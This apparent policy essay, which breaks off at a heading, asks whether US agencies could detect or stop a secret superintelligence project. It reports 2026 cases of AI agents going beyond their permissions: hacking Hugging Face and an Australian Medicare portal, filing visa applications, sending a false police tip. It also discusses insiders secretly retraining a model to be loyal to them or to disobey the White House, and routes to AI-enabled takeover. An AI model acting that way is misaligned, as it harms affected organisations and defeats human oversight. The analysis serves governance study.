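Counter-intelligence officers may get physically closer to a secret project than any regulator. In autumn 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable, the complaint alleges that executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with the government. Investigators on such a case could learn a lot about what the company was trying to protect. But the company is the victim in the case, and the investigators' job is to help it keep its secrets. An agent who learned that the company had a surprisingly powerful unreleased model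 might conclude only that it needed better security.

Officials also talk to the companies directly. After the June order, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Clayton, the intelligence director, wants this dialogue to be "candid and comprehensive" and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). Such contacts work well when a company wants something from the government, but they mostly run through the company's leaders. In version B, the insiders use these conversations to choose who finds out.

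### Legal limits and missing expertise

The intelligence agencies are good at finding secrets, but the law limits how most of them can investigate American companies. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Executive Order 12333 also bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of "United States persons". That category includes American citizens and most companies incorporated in the United States.

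The FBI has more freedom to investigate, because it can interview willing people without first having evidence of a particular crime. But if a company refuses to hand over its internal records, the bureau needs a warrant or some other legal process, and building a very capable AI system is not in itself a crime. Suspicion of fraud, export violations or foreign espionage could give the bureau grounds to demand the records, but the mere belief that a company is further ahead than it admits probably couldn't.

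An official who obtains the right document also has to understand it. Kokotajlo thinks that a president told about the project would lack the expertise to judge the company's case that its AI was safe, and would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them might leak. Fist and colleagues list the government's ability to understand automated research among seven areas that need work. Secrecy makes the lack of expertise worse, because an agency can't easily ask outside researchers about a system they don't know exists.

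### The incidents of 2026 as evidence on delay

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly interfered with computer systems belonging to other organisations, including governments. These were accidents, but they show how long it took people outside the companies to find out what the agents had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When those affected learned of it |
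|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications | May and August | Late September | Anthropic told officials on 8 October |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic told police on 7 October |

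The Australian case is the best documented. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. They waited about four more weeks before emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, learned of the breach on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

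The email reached the government 84 days after the breach. That is most of the four months between automated research and superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Informal contact may not have alerted the government either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian, says that Australia's acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman didn't mention the breach. This account is second-hand, and Altman may not have known about the breach.

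The Australians were slow to treat the breach as an AI safety issue after reading the email. The agency that ran the portal rated the incident's impact "low", which was reasonable for a website fault that exposed no patient records. Nobody had told Australia's AI Safety Institute until a member of a minister's staff asked about it on 19 September. The cybersecurity team had concentrated on the weakness in the portal. An AI specialist might have been more interested that an unreleased system had broken into a government computer because it couldn't find the figures it was looking for.

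Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did much better, disclosing the attack within days. But OpenAI had to search its own records before it could say, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. So the victim of a large attack may notice it quickly but need the developer's records to explain it.

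The visa applications went to a State Department website, and it was again Anthropic that reported them. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, dates 19 of them to August and one to May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025, but MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. The department processed none of the applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the case prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force. The force demanded that companies disclose such incidents immediately but named no penalty for failing to do so.

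Even a developer that is trying to find every incident can miss some in its own records. Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found three break-ins by the next day and told the organisations concerned on 27 July. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it only after assembling transcripts in August to share with METR, which uncovered a set that the scan had missed. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. An agency without access to those records could not have made such a search. The January case also suggests that outside reviewers can be useful before they read anything, because a company has to organise its records for them.

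### What accidents say about deliberate concealment

The 84 days don't measure how long insiders could hide a project, because much of the delay in these cases came from the developers' own ignorance. Insiders know about their project from the start and will tell the government when it suits them, if ever.

The comparison may also be unfair to the agencies. One agent visiting an obscure statistics page is a tiny event among billions of agent runs, while a secret superintelligence project would change how a company used its staff and computers for months. An agency looking for such changes would have much more evidence than Australia had in June.

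Even if the agencies found signs of a project, they might not learn what its AI can do. In the Australian, visa and Philadelphia cases, outsiders learned what had happened because a company searched its own records and chose to tell them. In version A, the insiders control those records, so the agencies would probably need an employee to talk, or an outside reviewer with real access, to be confident about what they had found.

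A secret project might be exposed by accident. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that were supposed to be isolated, and a hidden system could get into somebody else's computers in the same way. But by autumn 2026 there had been so many accidents that an official who heard of another would reasonably have suspected a badly run test rather than a secret superintelligence project. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* mentions that OpenAI's agents had meddled with sites belonging to the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

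### Foreign services and the threat of sabotage

Foreign intelligence services could find out before American ones. American law doesn't stop them from targeting an AI company in California, and they have no reason to wait for evidence of a crime. Kokotajlo expects China's leaders to learn what is happening even if the American public doesn't, just as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did.

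American agencies might then learn about an American project from the foreigners watching it. If the NSA lawfully intercepts foreign officials discussing a company's secret system, it can report what they said as foreign intelligence, usually withholding the names of Americans unless a recipient asks for them. In version A, the government could first hear of the project this way. In version B, the report may go to an official who is already involved in the project.

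Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states would do more than watch. They argue that rivals have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, because a country with a vastly more powerful AI could dominate them or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Sabotaging a large data centre is easier than defending one, so a government that wants a monopoly on superintelligence has to expect an attack and may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already exists among the leading AI powers.

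The main objection is that rivals can deter a project only if they see and understand it in time. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but automated research has no comparable moment when it visibly becomes dangerous. China may act too late if it waits until it is sure, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack ordinary commercial data centres and risk war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, clearer warnings and agreed steps of escalation to reduce misreading, but those would have to exist before the crisis. They could also reply that a state which fears for its survival won't wait for certainty, but this makes an attack more likely without helping the state identify the right target.

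Deterrence also works on governments, because a government can cancel a project to avoid an attack. In version A, Washington can't cancel the project because it doesn't know about it, and the insiders may not believe anyone has found them. Deterrence fits versions B and C better, since at least some officials could weigh the threat and stop the work.

If an attack did come, it might only delay superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect the standoff to postpone it rather than prevent it permanently. An American agency might also first learn of the project through the attack. Its officials would then see a foreign power attacking an American company, and their first instinct would probably be to protect the company.

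## Legal powers to stop a project, and their use in 2026

Congress has not given any official the power to stop an American company from training an AI system because of what the system could do. An agency that found a small group's project and judged it dangerous would have to rely on a law Congress wrote for another purpose, such as controlling exports or buying military equipment. Most of these laws deal with what a company sells, publishes or shares with foreigners.

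| Power | Who may use it | What it can order | Reach inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A licence before any foreign national gets the technology | Foreign staff only |
| Defense Production Act | President, who delegates to departments | Priority for government contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Possibly training, by taking the computing power |
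| Emergency economic powers | President, after declaring an emergency | A freeze or ban on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Only through foreign investors, suppliers or customers |
| Invention secrecy orders | Patent commissioner, at an agency's request | Silence about an invention in a patent application | Disclosure, but not use |
| Classification | President and officials he authorises | Secrecy for information the government owns, produces or controls | Mainly through contracts |
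| Supply-chain-risk designations | Defense secretary and, under one law, other agency heads | Exclusion from certain government purchases | None |

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. The same requirement can apply when a company shares that technology with its own foreign staff, so it may need a licence for a Canadian engineer to work on a model in San Francisco. It generally doesn't need one for staff with green cards, because the rules treat permanent residents like citizens.

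The department can move quickly because it doesn't have to publish a rule first. It can tell a single company, in an "is-informed letter", that a particular item now needs a licence. Anthropic received one in June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for that letter: the 2018 Act's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

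Mayer Brown's lawyers call several aspects of the letter novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers that training produces). It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. The letter also covered all foreigners, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

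Most of these objections concern customers. They would probably matter less if the department ordered a company to keep its foreign engineers from accessing the code and weights of an unreleased model, because showing source code to a foreign national is close to what the rules have long covered. Such an order would also be hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

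A lawful order of this kind would still leave the project's US citizens free to continue. A project with ten foreign members out of thirty would lose those ten, which could hurt it badly if they were its best engineers and AI could not yet replace them. But once AI was doing most of the research, the order would mainly reduce the number of people who knew about the project, which the insiders might welcome.

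### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies supply the military, put defence contracts ahead of their other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the government might use these powers to effectively ban private frontier training. It would run its own project and claim so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a competing model. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but the paper adds that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

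Of the powers in the table, this one comes closest to covering a secret training run by US citizens. Officials could take the chips without proving what the hidden model could do. But they would need a real defence use for the chips, and the Act allows general control of the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defence. A judge might well question whether the Pentagon needed one company's entire data centre. The maximum criminal penalty for disobedience is also small, a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, though the government can ask a court to order compliance.

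The Act can also support demands for information. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to require developers to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order applied to training, before any release, but it did not require specific tests or reports on particular capabilities. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

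### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or forbid transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions it among the laws that might apply to AI, depending on how an administration approaches the technology.

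The Act fits a small-group project badly because it requires a foreign threat, and the people who might misuse the AI are Americans. The government might still cut off the project's money or equipment by arguing that China could steal the model and by finding a foreign interest in the company's shares or chip contracts. Judges often defer to presidents on emergencies, but they enforce the Act's exceptions. In 2020 two federal courts blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok, largely because Congress had excluded "informational materials" and personal communications from the Act. An AI company could make a similar argument about a model's answers to its customers, though less easily about a training run that nobody outside the company sees.

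### Secrecy orders and classification

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to people who seek patents. If the Defense Department or another designated agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An order can cover an invention that the government neither owns nor paid for, such as the cryptographic device whose inventor received one in 1978. The applicant can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation.

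Leaders of a secret AI project can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. If they applied and received one, it would bar them from disclosing the invention but not from using it.

The power to classify information has a similar gap, because it generally doesn't cover a company's own research on its own computers. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classified information, applies only to information that the government owns, produced, had produced or controls. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act covers information about their design no matter who produces it. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. A ban on a company publishing its own findings would also face the First Amendment's strong presumption against such bans. The government lost on those grounds in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

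Once a company does AI work for the government under contract, officials can classify what it produces under that contract, and employees who talk about it may go to prison. These powers don't stop the work, and in version B, where a few White House officials are already involved, such a contract would give the insiders a legal way to silence their staff.

### Supply-chain-risk designations

Two laws let the government refuse to buy technology that it thinks somebody might tamper with. Under the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, the defense secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military and intelligence systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar but broader power, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's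 Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

These laws cover what the government and its contractors buy. A project that sells nothing to the government loses nothing if it is designated, and a company that does sell to the government can keep training models after a designation.

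### Seizing a company: the steel mills in 1952

Herd's officials might not use any of these laws. The president could instead order them to take over the company, citing his duty to protect the country, as President Truman tried to do with the steel industry.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger soldiers, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running them for the government. Laws at the time gave Truman some ways to requisition property or delay a strike, but he did not use them. The government later called one of these procedures too cumbersome for the crisis.

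The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the court that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Being commander-in-chief did not entitle him to seize private property at home to keep production going. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which treats a president's power as greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, which put Truman in the weakest position.

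A president who seized an AI company could argue that his case differed from Truman's because Congress has never considered and rejected a power to take over a superintelligence project. Justice Clark voted against Truman, but he thought a president may act in a grave emergency if Congress has laid down no procedure for it. A court might accept this argument if it believed the country was in immediate danger. The company would answer that Congress has passed detailed laws on exports, defence production and emergencies, and that the president cannot add a power to them whenever they fall short.

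Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, but an appeals court let him keep the mills until the Supreme Court decided. An AI company might likewise win its case only after the government had run its data centres for weeks. By then officials could have copied the models, dismissed the insiders or shut everything down, so the legal limit on seizure protects insiders less than the result in *Youngstown* suggests.

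### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government used some of these powers against a frontier developer. The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and had cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

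On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the designation implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and using the Act implied that it was essential to it.

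Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though some, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour after the post, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

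Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Within days, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The judge found it hard to reconcile the email with the memo. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it.

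Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on both supply-chain laws. It won most of its claims in the California case on 27 August, six months after Trump's post. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under the older law, and that this law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

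Anthropic lost in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military technology during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 Act to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not to retaliate for Anthropic's public statements. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it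 disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) still described the request as undecided in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

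The dispute shows that this administration will try to do serious damage to a leading AI company that refuses its terms. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the government wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and its measures cut off business without restricting which models Anthropic trained or how its own staff used them. The measures did not obviously weaken the company either. The judges in Washington noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

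### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government came closer to controlling Anthropic's models in June, when it ordered a stop to foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic published its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic later explained that it had no time to work out which users were foreign, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

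Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the release without finding a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

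The government said much less. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order. It required Anthropic, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick cited export laws but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Reddie reports that the process began when an Amazon researcher found a way round Fable's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told officials.

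Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the licence requirement for those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. More than a hundred companies and some government agencies could then use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

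On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick saying that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". It was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

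No court ruled on the directive during those 18 days. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied. A customer with employees in Canada brought the legal challenge that Mayer Brown describes, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

### Applying the two cases to a hidden project

The June directive is good evidence for one part of Herd's argument. A single letter, on doubtful legal grounds, cut off customers' access to a leading company's best models within hours. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, without an order. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may give up more than a court would require.

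But the government was reacting to a product on public sale, after a warning from another company's researcher, and outsiders could not test a hidden model. The directive also left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models and to train new ones. It did keep foreign staff away from the models for two weeks, so this power clearly extends inside a company. Neither the directive nor the Pentagon's measures are an example of the government stopping a secret training run, or stopping US citizens from using a model internally.

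The June letter was also unusually easy to enforce because Anthropic had a public product, customers who would notice if the product stayed on, and executives who obeyed an order they thought was wrong. In version A, the insiders are already deceiving the government and might also ignore a letter. Officials would then have to send people into the data centres, which requires a warrant, a new law or a president willing to act without authorization from Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

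Herd expects Congress to pass a new law very quickly if existing ones fall short. Congress moved quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days later. At that speed, Congress could act in time even on the timetable of *AI 2027*. But everyone in Congress knew about the attacks the day they happened, whereas someone would first have to tell members about a secret AI project and persuade them it was real.

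## What happens if the president backs the insiders

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the leaders of a secret AI project would want the president to know about it, even if they were working against everyone else's interests. His argument, which takes up a paragraph and a footnote in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, consists of five claims.

1. If the insiders keep the president in the dark and somebody on the staff talks, the White House may become alarmed and shut the project down.
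2. If they tell him first, he will protect them. They can say that the technology is extremely dangerous, that China must not get it, and that they need his help with security.
3. When somebody later talks, the president's first thought will be "Traitor!", and his staff can help to suppress or discredit the story.
4. Probably no other part of the government can shut the project down without his approval.
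5. So insiders will bring in the White House whatever their motives are.

The insiders' pitch to the president could be entirely true. An honest executive who feared Chinese spies would make the same pitch, so the president couldn't use it to distinguish an honest executive from an ambitious one.

If Kokotajlo is right, the agencies guard the project instead of blocking it. Once the president decides that the secret needs protecting, the FBI looks for leakers, the Defense Department vets the staff, and prosecutors charge anyone who discloses the classified parts. In *AI 2027*, the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped and catches the last Chinese spy. The same wiretap would catch an engineer who phoned a reporter. OpenBrain also pushes out AI safety sympathisers for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail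 because the president is already on its side.

The officials who do this work don't have to agree with the insiders or know what the project is for. An FBI agent investigating a leak of classified information, for example, is doing an ordinary part of the job.

### When insiders gain by telling the president

If the insiders tell the president, he may take the project away from them, but keeping quiet is also risky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody reveals the project before it succeeds, and a 70 per cent chance that a president who finds out this way shuts it down. Insiders who keep quiet then have a 42 per cent chance of losing the project this way.

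If the insiders tell the president at the start, there is a 20 per cent chance that he stops the project or takes it over at once. If he doesn't, there is only a 10 per cent chance that he turns against it after a leak. Overall, the insiders lose the project about 25 per cent of the time, so they do better by telling him than by keeping it from him. That remains true until the chance that he immediately stops the project or takes it over reaches about 38 per cent.

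The answer changes if automation has already removed most of the people who might talk. If the chance of a leak is 20 per cent instead of 60, insiders who stay silent lose the project only 14 per cent of the time, while those who tell the president lose it about 22 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for a project that still has a few hundred uneasy employees, and weaker for one that has shrunk to a dozen loyal ones, who might prefer to finish the work and tell the president afterwards.

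Kokotajlo could answer that, besides protecting the project from leaks, the president can help defend it against foreign spies, find it more computing power and keep regulators away. The president may also learn of the project from intercepted foreign communications, even if every employee stays silent. These are good reasons to expect version B, in which a few White House officials share the secret, but they don't make it certain.

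One reader of the essay asked whether developers who want regulation should keep the government out, so that it would shut the project down when it eventually discovered it. This strategy would follow from Kokotajlo's first claim, but it would be very risky because it works only if the government finds out in time.

### A president who wants control for himself

Thane Ruthenis, in a reply under the essay, expects the president to take the project rather than protect the people who started it. He thinks power after superintelligence will belong to whoever chooses the system's goals beforehand, which by default is the AI company's leadership. If they tell the president honestly what they have, Ruthenis expects him or the people around him to choose the goals instead. They might do this by threatening the developers with violence, or the president might quietly subvert democratic procedures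 while everyone pretends to believe in them. Ruthenis thinks the government could do this without provoking an armed uprising, partly because the public doesn't yet understand what is at stake.

Ruthenis and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Ruthenis describes a president who has heard the truth, and says in a footnote that if the developers deceive the president, they keep power. Kokotajlo's president cannot judge the company's safety case for himself and doesn't want many outside experts in the room. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much the president understands. He will probably protect the project if he thinks it is a very good weapon threatened by Chinese spies, but he has strong reason to take control of it if he believes that whoever controls a superintelligence controls the country.

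Future presidents may understand the risk of a few people using AI to seize power better than Kokotajlo assumes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes at length how this could happen. An executive who spoke to the White House only about Chinese spies might be questioned about this risk too.

Even a president who wants control may not get it by announcing a takeover. Kokotajlo says a tiny group will have to decide, among other things, whose side the AIs should take if the government and the company's leaders fall out. In *AI 2027*, the Spec, which sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave, is vague on this but seems to give the company's leaders the highest authority. A president could appoint a new director and find that the system still obeyed the old one. A chief executive with authority over the AI could also order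 it to make the next model secretly loyal to him, which would probably be legal, according to *AI 2027*.

Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay hoped the developers would use the same trick for a benign purpose. In the last week or two, they would ignore orders from the White House and retrain the AI to work for humanity, and by the time anyone noticed, it would be too late to change. The reader gave this only some chance. The president would have difficulty detecting such retraining because he needs people who can check what goals the AI has learned, and most of those people work for the insiders.

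If the president does succeed, he becomes the head of a small-group project himself, and the agencies go on guarding it.

### How the president would treat a whistleblower

A president who already knows about the project would probably see some whistleblowers as traitors, but not others. If an engineer tells a newspaper that the project is reckless, she exposes a secret he chose to keep, and perhaps his own recklessness. But he may well want to hear more if she tells his staff that the executives have hidden test results from him, or that the AI obeys them instead of him, because he is then one of the people they have wronged. Her message might not reach him, though, if it first goes to an official who is close to the company.

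In *AI 2027*, the president has known about the project for months when someone leaks the *New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, may be working against its makers. The White House was already nervous about how fast AI was improving, and it worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

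A president can therefore keep a project and drop the people who founded it, so his protection is less reliable for them than Kokotajlo's essay suggests. In the scenario, though, the leak caused a public outcry, and Congress subpoenaed officials and executives. If officials had suppressed the story, as the essay says they might, the White House would have felt much less pressure to change anything. The protest that saved the chief executive also required a large workforce, which a project with thirty people would not have.

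### Agencies that act without the president

Kokotajlo says other parts of the government "probably" couldn't shut the project down without the president, and for the federal agencies this is hard to dispute. The president can dismiss the people who run them, and an agency head who openly tried to seize the project would probably be fired the same day. The president also decides who may see classified information and can tell the Justice Department to drop an investigation. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution over their dealings with the department about investigations.

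Officials can also resist more quietly by delaying, asking for legal opinions, briefing a friendly senator or leaking to the press. Agencies compete for money and influence, so one that the White House has left out of the biggest project in the country has a strong motive to obstruct it. Kokotajlo treats the rest of the government as one obedient body, which it has never been.

But rivalry doesn't necessarily lead anyone to stop the work, because an agency may object only to who holds control. In the dispute of early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Claude with fewer restrictions and objected to a private company setting the terms. A general who complains that a chief executive has too much power over a military technology may be satisfied with a say in how the project is run. The insiders can win over one agency after another this way. Each bargain raises the chance of a leak because more people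 know the secret, but it also gives another agency a reason to want the project to succeed.

Seth Herd quotes Dave Kasten, who writes about AI policy, as dividing national security officials into two kinds. Some are careful people who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades. Others are willing to do something like Iran-Contra, the 1980s arms deals that officials hid from Congress.

Neither kind of official is an obvious obstacle to insiders who have the president's support. The careful ones might well see the danger, but they would raise it through the chain of command, which ends with the president. The reckless ones would act without permission, and one might sabotage the project if he considered it treasonous. But the officials behind Iran-Contra broke rules to carry out what they took to be the president's policy. Officials like that could be more useful to the insiders than to their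 opponents.

Officials may also refuse unlawful orders, and soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly criminal ones. Military law otherwise presumes that an order is lawful. An order to guard a data centre or vet an engineer would not look criminal to the person receiving it, even if the data centre housed the secret project. Refusals would matter more if the insiders later wanted troops to defy Congress or spies to watch the opposition, but by then the insiders might have AI systems to do some of this work.

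President Nixon's experience in October 1973 shows that officials' refusals can constrain a president when the public learns of them. He ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line fired the prosecutor. The refusals caused a public uproar, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. He left office the following August. Two resignations over a secret programme might cause no uproar, because the officials could not lawfully explain why they had resigned.

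### Courts and state governments

Judges don't answer to the president, but they can't act until somebody sues. The steel companies sued Truman, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon. In version B, the company is the government's willing partner, so it has nothing to sue about.

Other people might be able to sue. If the government took rival companies' data centres, those companies could go to court, and a footnote in *AI 2027* calls the prospect "a huge political and legal nightmare". It adds that the government might bring the rivals' chief executives into the project to placate them. A sacked employee could challenge her dismissal, but winning would not stop the training. Members of the public would struggle even to get a hearing. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the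 government would intercept their own communications. People who suspected that a secret AI project endangered them would have a similar problem.

Kokotajlo doesn't discuss state governments. The president can't dismiss their officials or pardon crimes under state law. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a breach of the state's AI law. That wouldn't stop a company with billions in revenue, and the Justice Department would probably argue that federal secrecy overrides the state's demands. But it would have to argue this in court, where other people might notice. States therefore seem more likely to expose a project than to end it.

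### What the president has to tell Congress

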